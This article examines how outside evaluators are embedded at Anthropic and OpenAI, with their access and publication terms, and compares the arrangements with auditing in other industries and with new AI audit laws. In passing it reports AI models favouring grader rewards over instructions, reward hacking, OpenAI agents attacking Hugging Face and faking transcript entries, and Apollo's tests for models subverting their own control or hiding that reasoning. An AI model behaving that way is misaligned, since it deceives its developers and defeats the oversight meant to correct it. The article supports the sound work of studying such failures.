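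Evaluators inside a company can also study a model during training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured what a grader would reward over what users or OpenAI's leaders had asked for as reinforcement learning went on. An outsider with only the finished model might notice this preference but could not see it grow. Tracing its growth requires checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at several points in training, and can show the developer which stage to change.

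The other advantage of embedding is access to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots." Much of what evaluators need to know is also hard to ask for specifically. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, learned of the faked transcript entries only on their third visit.

Two earlier exercises had tried this kind of access. In one, METR reported in March 2026, a member of its staff spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. The other was the summer test of OpenAI's monitoring by two researchers from METR and Redwood Research. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers, who used company devices that never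 left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not disclose the redactions on their own authority, so readers could not tell how much was missing. OpenAI said it had since patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

### Bargaining over publication

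On 18 September, six days after the pledges, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed an open letter on how embedding should work, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for evaluators to have full editorial control. They also said that no AI developer should own or govern an evaluator, have other significant commercial business with it, or make a payment that depends on its findings. They wanted each company to embed several organisations with different expertise, and to let them say where they disagreed with each other and with the company's staff. They asked evaluators to be open about their methods, findings, access and terms of work.

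Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed, according to one of them. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

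Both precautions would protect secrets but weaken the evaluation somewhat. An engineer may say less about a problem when a colleague from the company is listening. A ban on working at two developers at once would force a small organisation to split its experts into separate teams. Nobody could then compare the companies from direct experience, the way METR compared four of them earlier in the year.

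Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe *all* of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Neither company directly contradicted the anonymous sources. Anthropic confirmed that some evaluators would need its approval, and a company that can remove particular facts does not need approval rights over the full text. The terms that both companies later announced show that control over publication was in dispute, though people on one side of a negotiation may exaggerate the other side's demands.

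### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of evaluators. CNA reports that evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may redact their reports and they may challenge the redactions in public. METR has similar publication rights to the middle tier and much wider access.

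The lowest tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has some reason to be careful, because a detailed account of what a model knows about weapons could itself be dangerous. SecureBio has already published a pilot review of the previous risk report. But Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review, so SecureBio is writing that review knowing that the company it is assessing will decide whether to grant them.

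METR's access is limited too, and excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the model's internal design). Architecture matters more for safety than it may seem to. When METR judged earlier in 2026 that people could still usefully monitor the reasoning of several companies' models, it relied partly on information about how those models worked internally. If a future Claude model did more of its reasoning in a form that nobody can read, METR might have to rely on Anthropic to disclose this.

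### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI named its evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, have published their terms, which appear below beside METR's terms at Anthropic. Some of METR's terms come from *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, UA.News' summary of a TechCrunch report.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
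|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Duration | Began in October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Open to evaluators | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, many transcripts, safety documents |
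| Closed | Customer data, legally privileged information, architecture | Internal Slack; anything OpenAI withholds on grounds of security, feasibility or intellectual property | Internal Slack; any further access that OpenAI declines |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff on an approved list; others only once OpenAI knows | Approved researchers |
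| Publication | No company veto | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR may dispute in public | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo may explain the effect | Non-public information; Transluce may say if this affected its conclusions |
| Money | No payment for risk assessments | Apollo excludes staff with a financial interest in the developer | No payment; OpenAI supplies computing, devices and workspace |

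Transluce will examine the tests that OpenAI uses after training to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will report which requests for more access OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. That record should be useful even if the findings are dull, because it will show how much access OpenAI is willing to give.

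Transluce may publish results only on models that OpenAI has released. This is the most serious restriction in its terms, because internal-only models are one of the main reasons to embed evaluators at all. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, including its raw chain of thought. Its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests failed badly on an unreleased model, it could tell the committee but could not publish the result.

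METR's work at OpenAI focuses on the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the plan in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). METR will use checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run to look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, and will choose its own priorities within the run. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment of its monitoring. The largest run is a sensible place to look for new kinds of misbehaviour, but METR will learn little about problems that began in other training.

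Goodfire, the fourth organisation, studies the internal workings of models. It will monitor and debug training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its role differs from an auditor's because it works mainly for OpenAI's own staff. Its work could make OpenAI's models safer while giving the public little information about their safety.

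### Apollo's four claims

Apollo wants to know whether OpenAI's models engage in "subversion", by which it means attempts to undermine the alignment or control of themselves or their successors. It will test four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

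Apollo's claims are specific, so they are easier to refute than a general verdict that a model is "aligned", which can mean many things. One authentic transcript of a model switching off its own monitor during OpenAI's internal work would refute the claim about internal use, however well the model behaved elsewhere.

The claims also need different kinds of evidence. For the work on training incentives, OpenAI will supply training data, records of its changes to the training, and checkpoints that Apollo can test. To check internal use, Apollo has to search records of what the models did for OpenAI's staff. An outsider with an API could attempt only the evaluations and red-teaming, and only on the versions OpenAI offered.

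The claims about tests and internal use both depend on detectability. Suppose a model attempted subversion four times during internal use. If each attempt had a 90% chance of showing in the model's written reasoning, the chance that none showed would be one in 10,000. If each had only a 30% chance, the chance that none showed would be 24%. These figures assume the attempts are independent. A model that had learned to keep such plans out of its reasoning would probably do so every time, so a search that found nothing would be even weaker evidence that it had made no attempts. Apollo will cover all three topics in the same report, and readers should look at the part on detectability first.

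The claim about training may be the hardest for OpenAI to defend. The company admitted in its report on the Hugging Face attack that training sometimes rewarded cheating. Cheating on a task differs from undermining human control, but it could develop into that. Apollo's verdict will therefore depend on where it draws the line between the two, and would be more convincing if Apollo drew that line before seeing the data.

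### Facts that come from staff

Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

A good argument for such a rule is that employees repeat rumours and misremember things, and many know only their own team's work. A formal statement also commits the company more firmly than a remark over lunch, and checking it can expose a mistake, as Anthropic found in 2025 with its answer about training pressure. The rule also lets Apollo use a conversation as a lead. If an engineer mentions a training exercise that rewarded deception, Apollo can search for it in the training data and publish what it finds without an attestation.

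When the evidence is somewhere Apollo cannot look, OpenAI decides whether the public hears the fact, and a refusal to attest to it is hard to interpret. OpenAI ought to refuse if the employee's statement is false, but it may also refuse if the statement is true and confidential. Suppose it refuses to attest to every false statement and half of the true ones. A refusal is then twice as likely when the statement is false, so a reader who had given it an even chance of being true should lower that to one in three. OpenAI could remove much of this ambiguity by saying whether it refused because the statement was false or because it was confidential.

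Apollo's access to staff is narrow. OpenAI chooses the people on the approved list, and if anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Suppose five of 100 relevant employees know about a problem. If OpenAI picked 20 of the 100 at random for the list, there would still be about a one in three chance that it included none of the five. Those left off the list could come forward, but not in confidence. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers only weeks earlier, in a dispute partly about contact with outside evaluators, so some employees may decide not to take the risk.

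OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that assessors have a way to get company statements about things they learn informally. OpenAI controls both options, but they are better than a flat ban. Anthropic told its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, which gives an employee much less reason to hesitate.

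### Who chooses the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI each decided which organisations to admit. OpenAI also approves the individual members of Transluce's team, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is unavoidable when outsiders will see valuable secrets. But a company that chooses its own evaluators can avoid those it expects to be troublesome, and evaluators may hold back criticism in the hope of being chosen again.

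So far, the companies do not seem to have chosen evaluators for being compliant. METR had already criticised Anthropic's risk reports and helped to expose how many OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. Mowshowitz, who is critical of OpenAI's terms, calls its four evaluators "good picks". The danger is greater in later rounds, when an evaluator has built its staff and research programme around access that the company can decline to renew.

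Accenture's role at Anthropic raises a more direct conflict of interest. In September Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. The planned work includes testing models, attacking their safeguards and assessing whether they behave as intended. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic also announced a multi-year partnership to bring Claude to Accenture's corporate clients, so a damaging finding about Claude could hurt Accenture's sales.

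This arrangement does not appear to meet the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developer. It comes closer to meeting Anthropic's own standard, which is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture has many other clients and would survive losing Anthropic, so in that sense it depends on Anthropic less than a small nonprofit that needs access to Anthropic's models. But a partner can have a strong interest in a product's success without depending on it. Anthropic describes its partnerships other than METR's as early, with more limited access and publication rights, so for now the public will have to rely less on Faculty.

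Payment is a problem even without a business partnership. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asking who will pay for the evaluators' work and how they will support themselves. METR and Transluce avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing money from the developer, but they then have to raise funds elsewhere, and many of the donors who care about AI safety made their fortunes in technology.

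In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's own standard, AEF-1, leaves such ties largely unexamined. He objects that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that an evaluator's donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. To illustrate, he imagines an evaluator who co-founded the company under review and gave his shares to his sister. Their father's charity funds his work, and during the evaluation his sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

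The example is deliberately extreme, and a gap in a standard does not prove that anyone has exploited it. Evaluators may also follow stricter rules of their own. Apollo Research, for instance, bars anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it. Pending job offers are the most realistic of Bak-Coleman's worries for embedded staff, who spend months beside people who could hire them. His concern about future access is harder to address, because disclosure doesn't stop an evaluator from wanting to be invited back. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, so readers of its report should consider both what Transluce discloses and what AEF-1 doesn't require it to disclose.

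### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's pilots do not provide the employee-like access that Altman promised. Transluce says in its announcement that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Von Arx told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI described METR's assignment as "less expansive" than METR's October proposal. METR had said that evaluators studying unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the article's criticism rests on published terms.

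OpenAI has defended the depth of the access without claiming that it equals an employee's. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said that evaluators would see some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen for their importance to particular safety claims. A spokeswoman told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. In its announcement, OpenAI linked the pilots to its commitments under the voluntary White House accord on AI. Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge, and he fears that the company is retreating from that pledge.

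Starting with narrow assignments is a reasonable way to learn how to work with outsiders, and Transluce says the two sides intend a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027. But Altman's pledge was not limited to a later phase, and Anthropic gave METR much wider access within about a month of its own pledge. OpenAI may have had more reason for caution. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in the week of the announcement, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Evaluators' reports could become evidence in such a case, which would explain why OpenAI wants to control what they publish. The public has reason to want them to publish freely for the same reason.

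The terms are still better than those of the summer exercise. METR and Redwood could not disclose OpenAI's redactions independently, while Apollo and Transluce can explain how redactions affect their conclusions. Apollo says OpenAI cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. By early December Apollo was nevertheless disputing the scope of its work, and it was at least able to do so in public.

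### What deep access has produced so far

The pilots at OpenAI have only just begun, and Transluce's six-week pilot runs into January 2027. The best indication of what evaluators can learn from deep access is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November after an 11-week investigation. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. But METR had the kind of access that embedding should provide, including staff interviews and test scores for unreleased models.

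METR's main finding was that Anthropic's models had been improving faster since October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports an estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on an index that combines many benchmarks. METR attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

Outsiders could have learned part of this. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic had already published an estimate of about 1.7 in a system card. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with METR's margin of uncertainty. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models still matter, because their scores make it hard to defend the idea that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then returned to its old pace. The public models alone left that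 explanation open. METR learned of three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October, and nobody outside could have tested any of them.

METR's explanation of the speed-up depended even more on inside information. Models can improve faster simply because a company spends more on training them. METR said it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. An outsider could only have guessed at this from the company's spending and chip purchases.

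Some of the inside evidence was much weaker. In informal Slack polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure has the same weakness as the earlier staff surveys, but it could still be consistent with a doubling of progress. If staff worked 12 times as fast on 55% of the work that goes into a model, and no faster on the rest, all the work together would take about half as long.

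The finding that most clearly required inside access concerned Anthropic's own candour, because only someone with both the public and private versions of its August risk report could have noticed it. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but it sounded more certain than Anthropic's staff were.

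The distinction matters because the speed of research bears on Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR thought the company's models had plausibly already crossed that threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read the assessment but described it as her colleagues' work, went further and said the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed.

Readers still have to take much of the assessment on trust. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but it says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions include METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress, which bears directly on whether the acceleration will continue. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure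 how to combine it. Another expert might therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence, but outside experts can't see the redacted parts.

METR limited the damage by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Its verdict is also somewhat more credible because it contradicted the impression left by Anthropic's public report. But the contradiction did Anthropic little harm. Amodei had already named AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern when he called for a slowdown, and McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A finding that the company disputed and that embarrassed it would be a stronger test.

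Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could speed up its rivals. That covers much more than customer data, legal privilege and model architecture, which UA.News gives as examples of what Anthropic can remove under METR's new terms. If the new categories are as narrow as those examples suggest, METR's next report from inside Anthropic should include much more of its evidence. Even if Anthropic again removes most of what METR found informative, METR will be free to say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

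## What auditing in other industries shows, and the AI laws that borrow from it

Embedded evaluation of AI developers is too new to show whether evaluators report more leniently on a company that chose them or worked beside them for months. Other industries have used hired auditors and resident inspectors for decades, and research there provides good evidence on what happens when the inspected company controls the inspector's income. The evidence on long contact is weaker, and some of it suggests that familiarity helps.

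### Gujarat's pollution auditors

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure its pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertified auditors every two years and could decertify them for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

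Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery placed about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool instead of from the plant.
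- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

The flat fee was 45,000 rupees. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000 to carry out, but plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000. Many auditors had apparently saved money by skipping some of the readings.

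The researchers also sent the engineers to plants outside the trial scheme to measure how honest auditors were under the old rules. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

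The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings typically vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully for plants that had neither chosen nor paid them. The difference therefore came from the auditors' incentives, not from the lottery picking more honest firms.

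The study's figures also show how informative the auditors' reports were. Under the old rules, about 44% of the engineers' readings were over the limit, and an auditor's report that a reading was compliant should have lowered the estimated chance of a violation only to about 34%. Under the new rules, a compliant report should have lowered it from about 38% to 8%. The likelihood ratio in favour of compliance rose from about 1.5 to 7, assuming that auditors never reported a compliant reading as over the limit.

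Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they could not measure what each contributed. They argue that the parts support one another, since an auditor paid a higher fee could still invent readings, and re-checks would do less if auditors still won business by being known as lenient. They cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was fairly high. Even the full package did not end false reporting. Under the new rules, 39% of auditors' smoke readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

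The finding about incentives applies to AI, but the incentive that matters can be access rather than money. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, so paying it from a central pool would change little. But it depends on developers for access, and they can decline to renew it, just as a plant could drop a strict auditor. A comparable reform would require developers to admit an evaluator they had not chosen. Gujarat's regulator had the authority to impose such a rule on plants. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the regulator approved the changes being tested and was part of the study team.

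Random assignment also needs enough evaluators to choose from. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were working in the first year, and all did much the same job. Only a handful of organisations have the skills to evaluate AI, and they specialise, so a lottery might send biosecurity experts to examine how a company monitors its AI agents.

The larger obstacle is the lack of an agreed standard. The smoke limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two competent engineers with the same instruments should get similar readings. Anthropic's threshold for weapons help is whether a model can "functionally substitute" for a world-leading specialist, and two evaluators could disagree about that without either being lenient. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing AI systems, found that over 66% of the audits it covered were only concepts or proposals, and that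 more than half of the documents specified no role for an auditor. Models also change faster than factories, so a second evaluator who arrives ten days later may test a different version unless the developer has kept the earlier one.

### Sponsored drug research

Medicine has much more evidence on whether findings differ with who pays, though it does not come from an experiment. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review from Cochrane, a nonprofit network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared manufacturers' studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Manufacturers' studies were 27% more likely to find that a product worked (95% confidence interval 17% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (19% to 51%). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the results and low for the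 conclusions.

If 60% of independent studies favoured a product, a relative increase of 34% would mean that about 80% of sponsored studies did. About half of the expected unfavourable conclusions would then be missing. That is a large distortion, but the cancer drug study that Goldman cites implies a larger one, with seven in eight missing.

Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment), so poor technique did not explain the gap. The innocent explanation, as with the cancer drugs, is that companies fund the more promising products. But companies can also design a sound trial around a favourable question, for example by comparing their drug with too low a dose of a rival's. Cochrane's reviewers attribute the gap to an industry bias that the standard checks miss, although this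 kind of comparison cannot rule out the innocent explanation.

A checklist for AI reports, such as the STREAM standard, could miss the same kind of bias, because a developer may describe every test in full but have chosen the tests on which its model looks safest. Cochrane also found that conclusions agreed with results 17% less often in sponsored studies, so readers of a system card should compare its verdict with the scores. Sponsorship bias is harder to measure in AI because few independent studies cover the same model version as the developer's.

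### Auditor tenure

Research on financial auditors shows that time with a client affects their work. An auditor does not know at first where the client's accounts are likely to be wrong, and after ten years may have stopped looking for errors.

Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002), in *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports*, grouped American companies by how long the same firm had audited them. They judged quality from accruals, the parts of a company's accounts that depend most on managers' estimates. Accounts were less reliable when the auditor had served for only two or three years than when it had served for four to eight, but they were no worse after nine years or more. Carcello and Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, compared companies that US regulators had cited for fraud with similar companies that had not been cited. They found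 more fraud in an auditor's first three years but no increase after long service.

The results are less reassuring for individual auditors. *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality* (Carey and Simnett, 2006) found that Australian audit partners who had led a company's audits for more than seven years were less likely to warn that it might fail when it was struggling.

None of these studies assigned auditors at random. Companies in trouble may change auditors more often, so new auditors may inherit worse accounts rather than miss more problems. Still, the pattern fits the American rule, which makes the lead partner step aside after five years but lets the firm stay. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission argued for rotating firms in the debate over the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but Congress did not require it. The European Union makes large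 listed companies change audit firms, usually after ten years. In Gujarat, false reporting was widespread despite a three-year limit on audit firms, since each plant also chose its next firm.

Short assignments in AI, such as Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI, carry the risks of an auditor's first years with a client. But familiarity may start to do more harm than good sooner than it does in accounting, because knowledge of a model goes out of date within months and friendships with its developers last longer. Replacing individual auditors while keeping the same organisation would preserve much of what they had learned, though a team of six can't do this often.

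### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Resident inspectors are the closest precedent for embedded evaluators. US regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks, with access to records and staff. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervision had failed. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described examiners who deferred to the banks and feared contradicting their superiors, and whose findings were weakened by the search for consensus inside the Fed. Some people he interviewed spoke of capture, meaning that examiners had come to see matters as the bank did, and one said it had set in within three weeks.

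Beim relied on about two dozen interviews, held when everybody knew that supervision had failed, and he had no comparison group. His report therefore can't show how much the examiners' closeness to the banks contributed. It does show that independent pay is not enough, since supervision failed even though the Fed employed the examiners and no bank could dismiss them. Part of the problem was inside the Fed, where examiners had to get their findings past cautious colleagues.

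A later dispute raised the same concern. The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra in 2011 and placed her at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest, and says her superiors pressed her to change this finding. The Fed dismissed her in 2012 and denied that her finding was the reason. A court rejected her lawsuit on legal grounds without settling what had happened. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* used in 2014 reports. Listeners could judge some of the exchanges for themselves, which is not yet possible in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals.

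The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants and generally moves them after seven years so that they stay objective. Federal rules require plants to give inspectors the same immediate access that regular employees have, and forbid staff to announce an inspector's presence unless the inspector asks. Plants pay for most of the regulator's work through fees, but they do not choose the inspectors.

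Even under these conditions, inspectors can miss a problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had developed for years while resident inspectors worked at the site. Congress's Government Accountability Office later concluded that the regulator should have identified or prevented it. The seven-year limit protects against a plausible danger, but it is not evidence of how quickly inspectors lose their objectivity.

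*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites nuclear power and banking as precedents for on-site review. It recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter, because AI advances too quickly for occasional visits. It also suggests supervising evaluators and requiring a cooling-off period before they can work elsewhere, mainly to protect the developer's secrets. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions between AI companies and auditors, to protect independence. Banking already requires senior examiners to wait a year before taking a job at a bank they recently examined.

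AI evaluators have neither an inspector's legal right of entry nor a detailed technical standard to inspect against. A nuclear inspector can check a valve against the plant's licence, and much of the equipment stays the same for decades. An evaluator at an AI company may have to work out what counts as a fault in systems that the company replaces within the year. The evaluator therefore relies more on explanations from staff, and the examiners Beim described show the risks of such reliance.

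### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further than any other law in requiring outside audits of AI developers. From 2028, developers must commission an independent audit every year if they have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Capitol News Illinois reports that New York's similar law required only one audit, when a developer became large enough for the law to apply.

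The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the part of the Act that covers safety frameworks. Each company writes its own framework, which sets out how it identifies and manages catastrophic risks, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities. An auditor could find that a developer had followed all its own rules without deciding whether those rules were adequate. The same part of the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Since auditors may read unredacted versions of documents published under the Act, they could catch a public statement that was more confident than the private evidence, as METR did with Anthropic's August risk report.

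Developers choose and pay their auditors. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment must not depend on the audit's result. Developers must give auditors all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but they may require auditors to review the materials at the developers' offices and may restrict note-taking.

These rules resemble the system that failed in Gujarat, and in some respects they have fewer safeguards. The Act requires auditors to demonstrate competence but not to hold a state certificate, and it doesn't limit how long they may serve. A developer cannot pay extra for a favourable report, but it can hire a different auditor the following year. Illinois improves on Gujarat's old rules by making reports public. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must name the people involved, describe the methods and disclose conflicts of interest. An auditor that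 repeatedly misses problems that outsiders later discover would risk its reputation.

The Act does not define "financial interest". If the term covers only shares and similar stakes, Accenture's partnership to sell Claude to corporate clients might not disqualify its subsidiary Faculty from auditing Anthropic. If it also covers joint business, the partnership probably would.

The developer receives the full report and has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe the kind of information removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, and the access they can request is also subject to redactions. But the Act exempts any unredacted audit report they hold from freedom of information requests,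 so the legislature apparently expected that they might sometimes obtain one.

The Act lets developers impose confidentiality requirements and gives auditors no explicit right to dispute redactions in public. METR negotiated such a right with Anthropic. The public could therefore learn less from a statutory audit than from a voluntary one about whether the redacted text matters.

### California, Europe and the White House accord

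California has concentrated on deciding who may act as an auditor. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that on 9 September the state enacted its law on independent verification organisations, which check whether an AI system meets a set standard. These organisations can seek official designation from the state's Government Operations Agency by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. A related law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Designation under SB 813 could help a careful buyer avoid an unqualified auditor, but the law does not require any developer to hire a designated organisation.

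The scope of designated organisations' checks is still somewhat undecided. The California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier version of the bill described audits against state law and assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The assessments could cover more than a company's own promises, but only if somebody writes a standard stricter than current law.

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock et al.). The developer appoints these evaluators, and may go without them if an early search finds nobody suitable or if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The first exception makes sense while qualified evaluators are scarce, but the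 second is riskier, because a mistake about the older model would also remove the outside check on the newer one.

Under the Code, developers send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. The report should include any available reports from external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and those evaluators should keep control over publishing their findings. This gives the regulator a better chance of seeing the evaluators' own words rather than only the company's summary.

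The White House accord of September 2026 includes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and unenforceable, so a company that disliked its auditor's work could end the arrangement without breaking any law.

### Verification organisations and the risk of capture

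Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) give the fullest criticism of these arrangements in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. They warn that developers could capture evaluation by deciding what to test, on what terms and for whose benefit, even if evaluators were formally independent. Several of the researchers work at organisations in the evaluation business, so they have an interest in how lawmakers shape the market.

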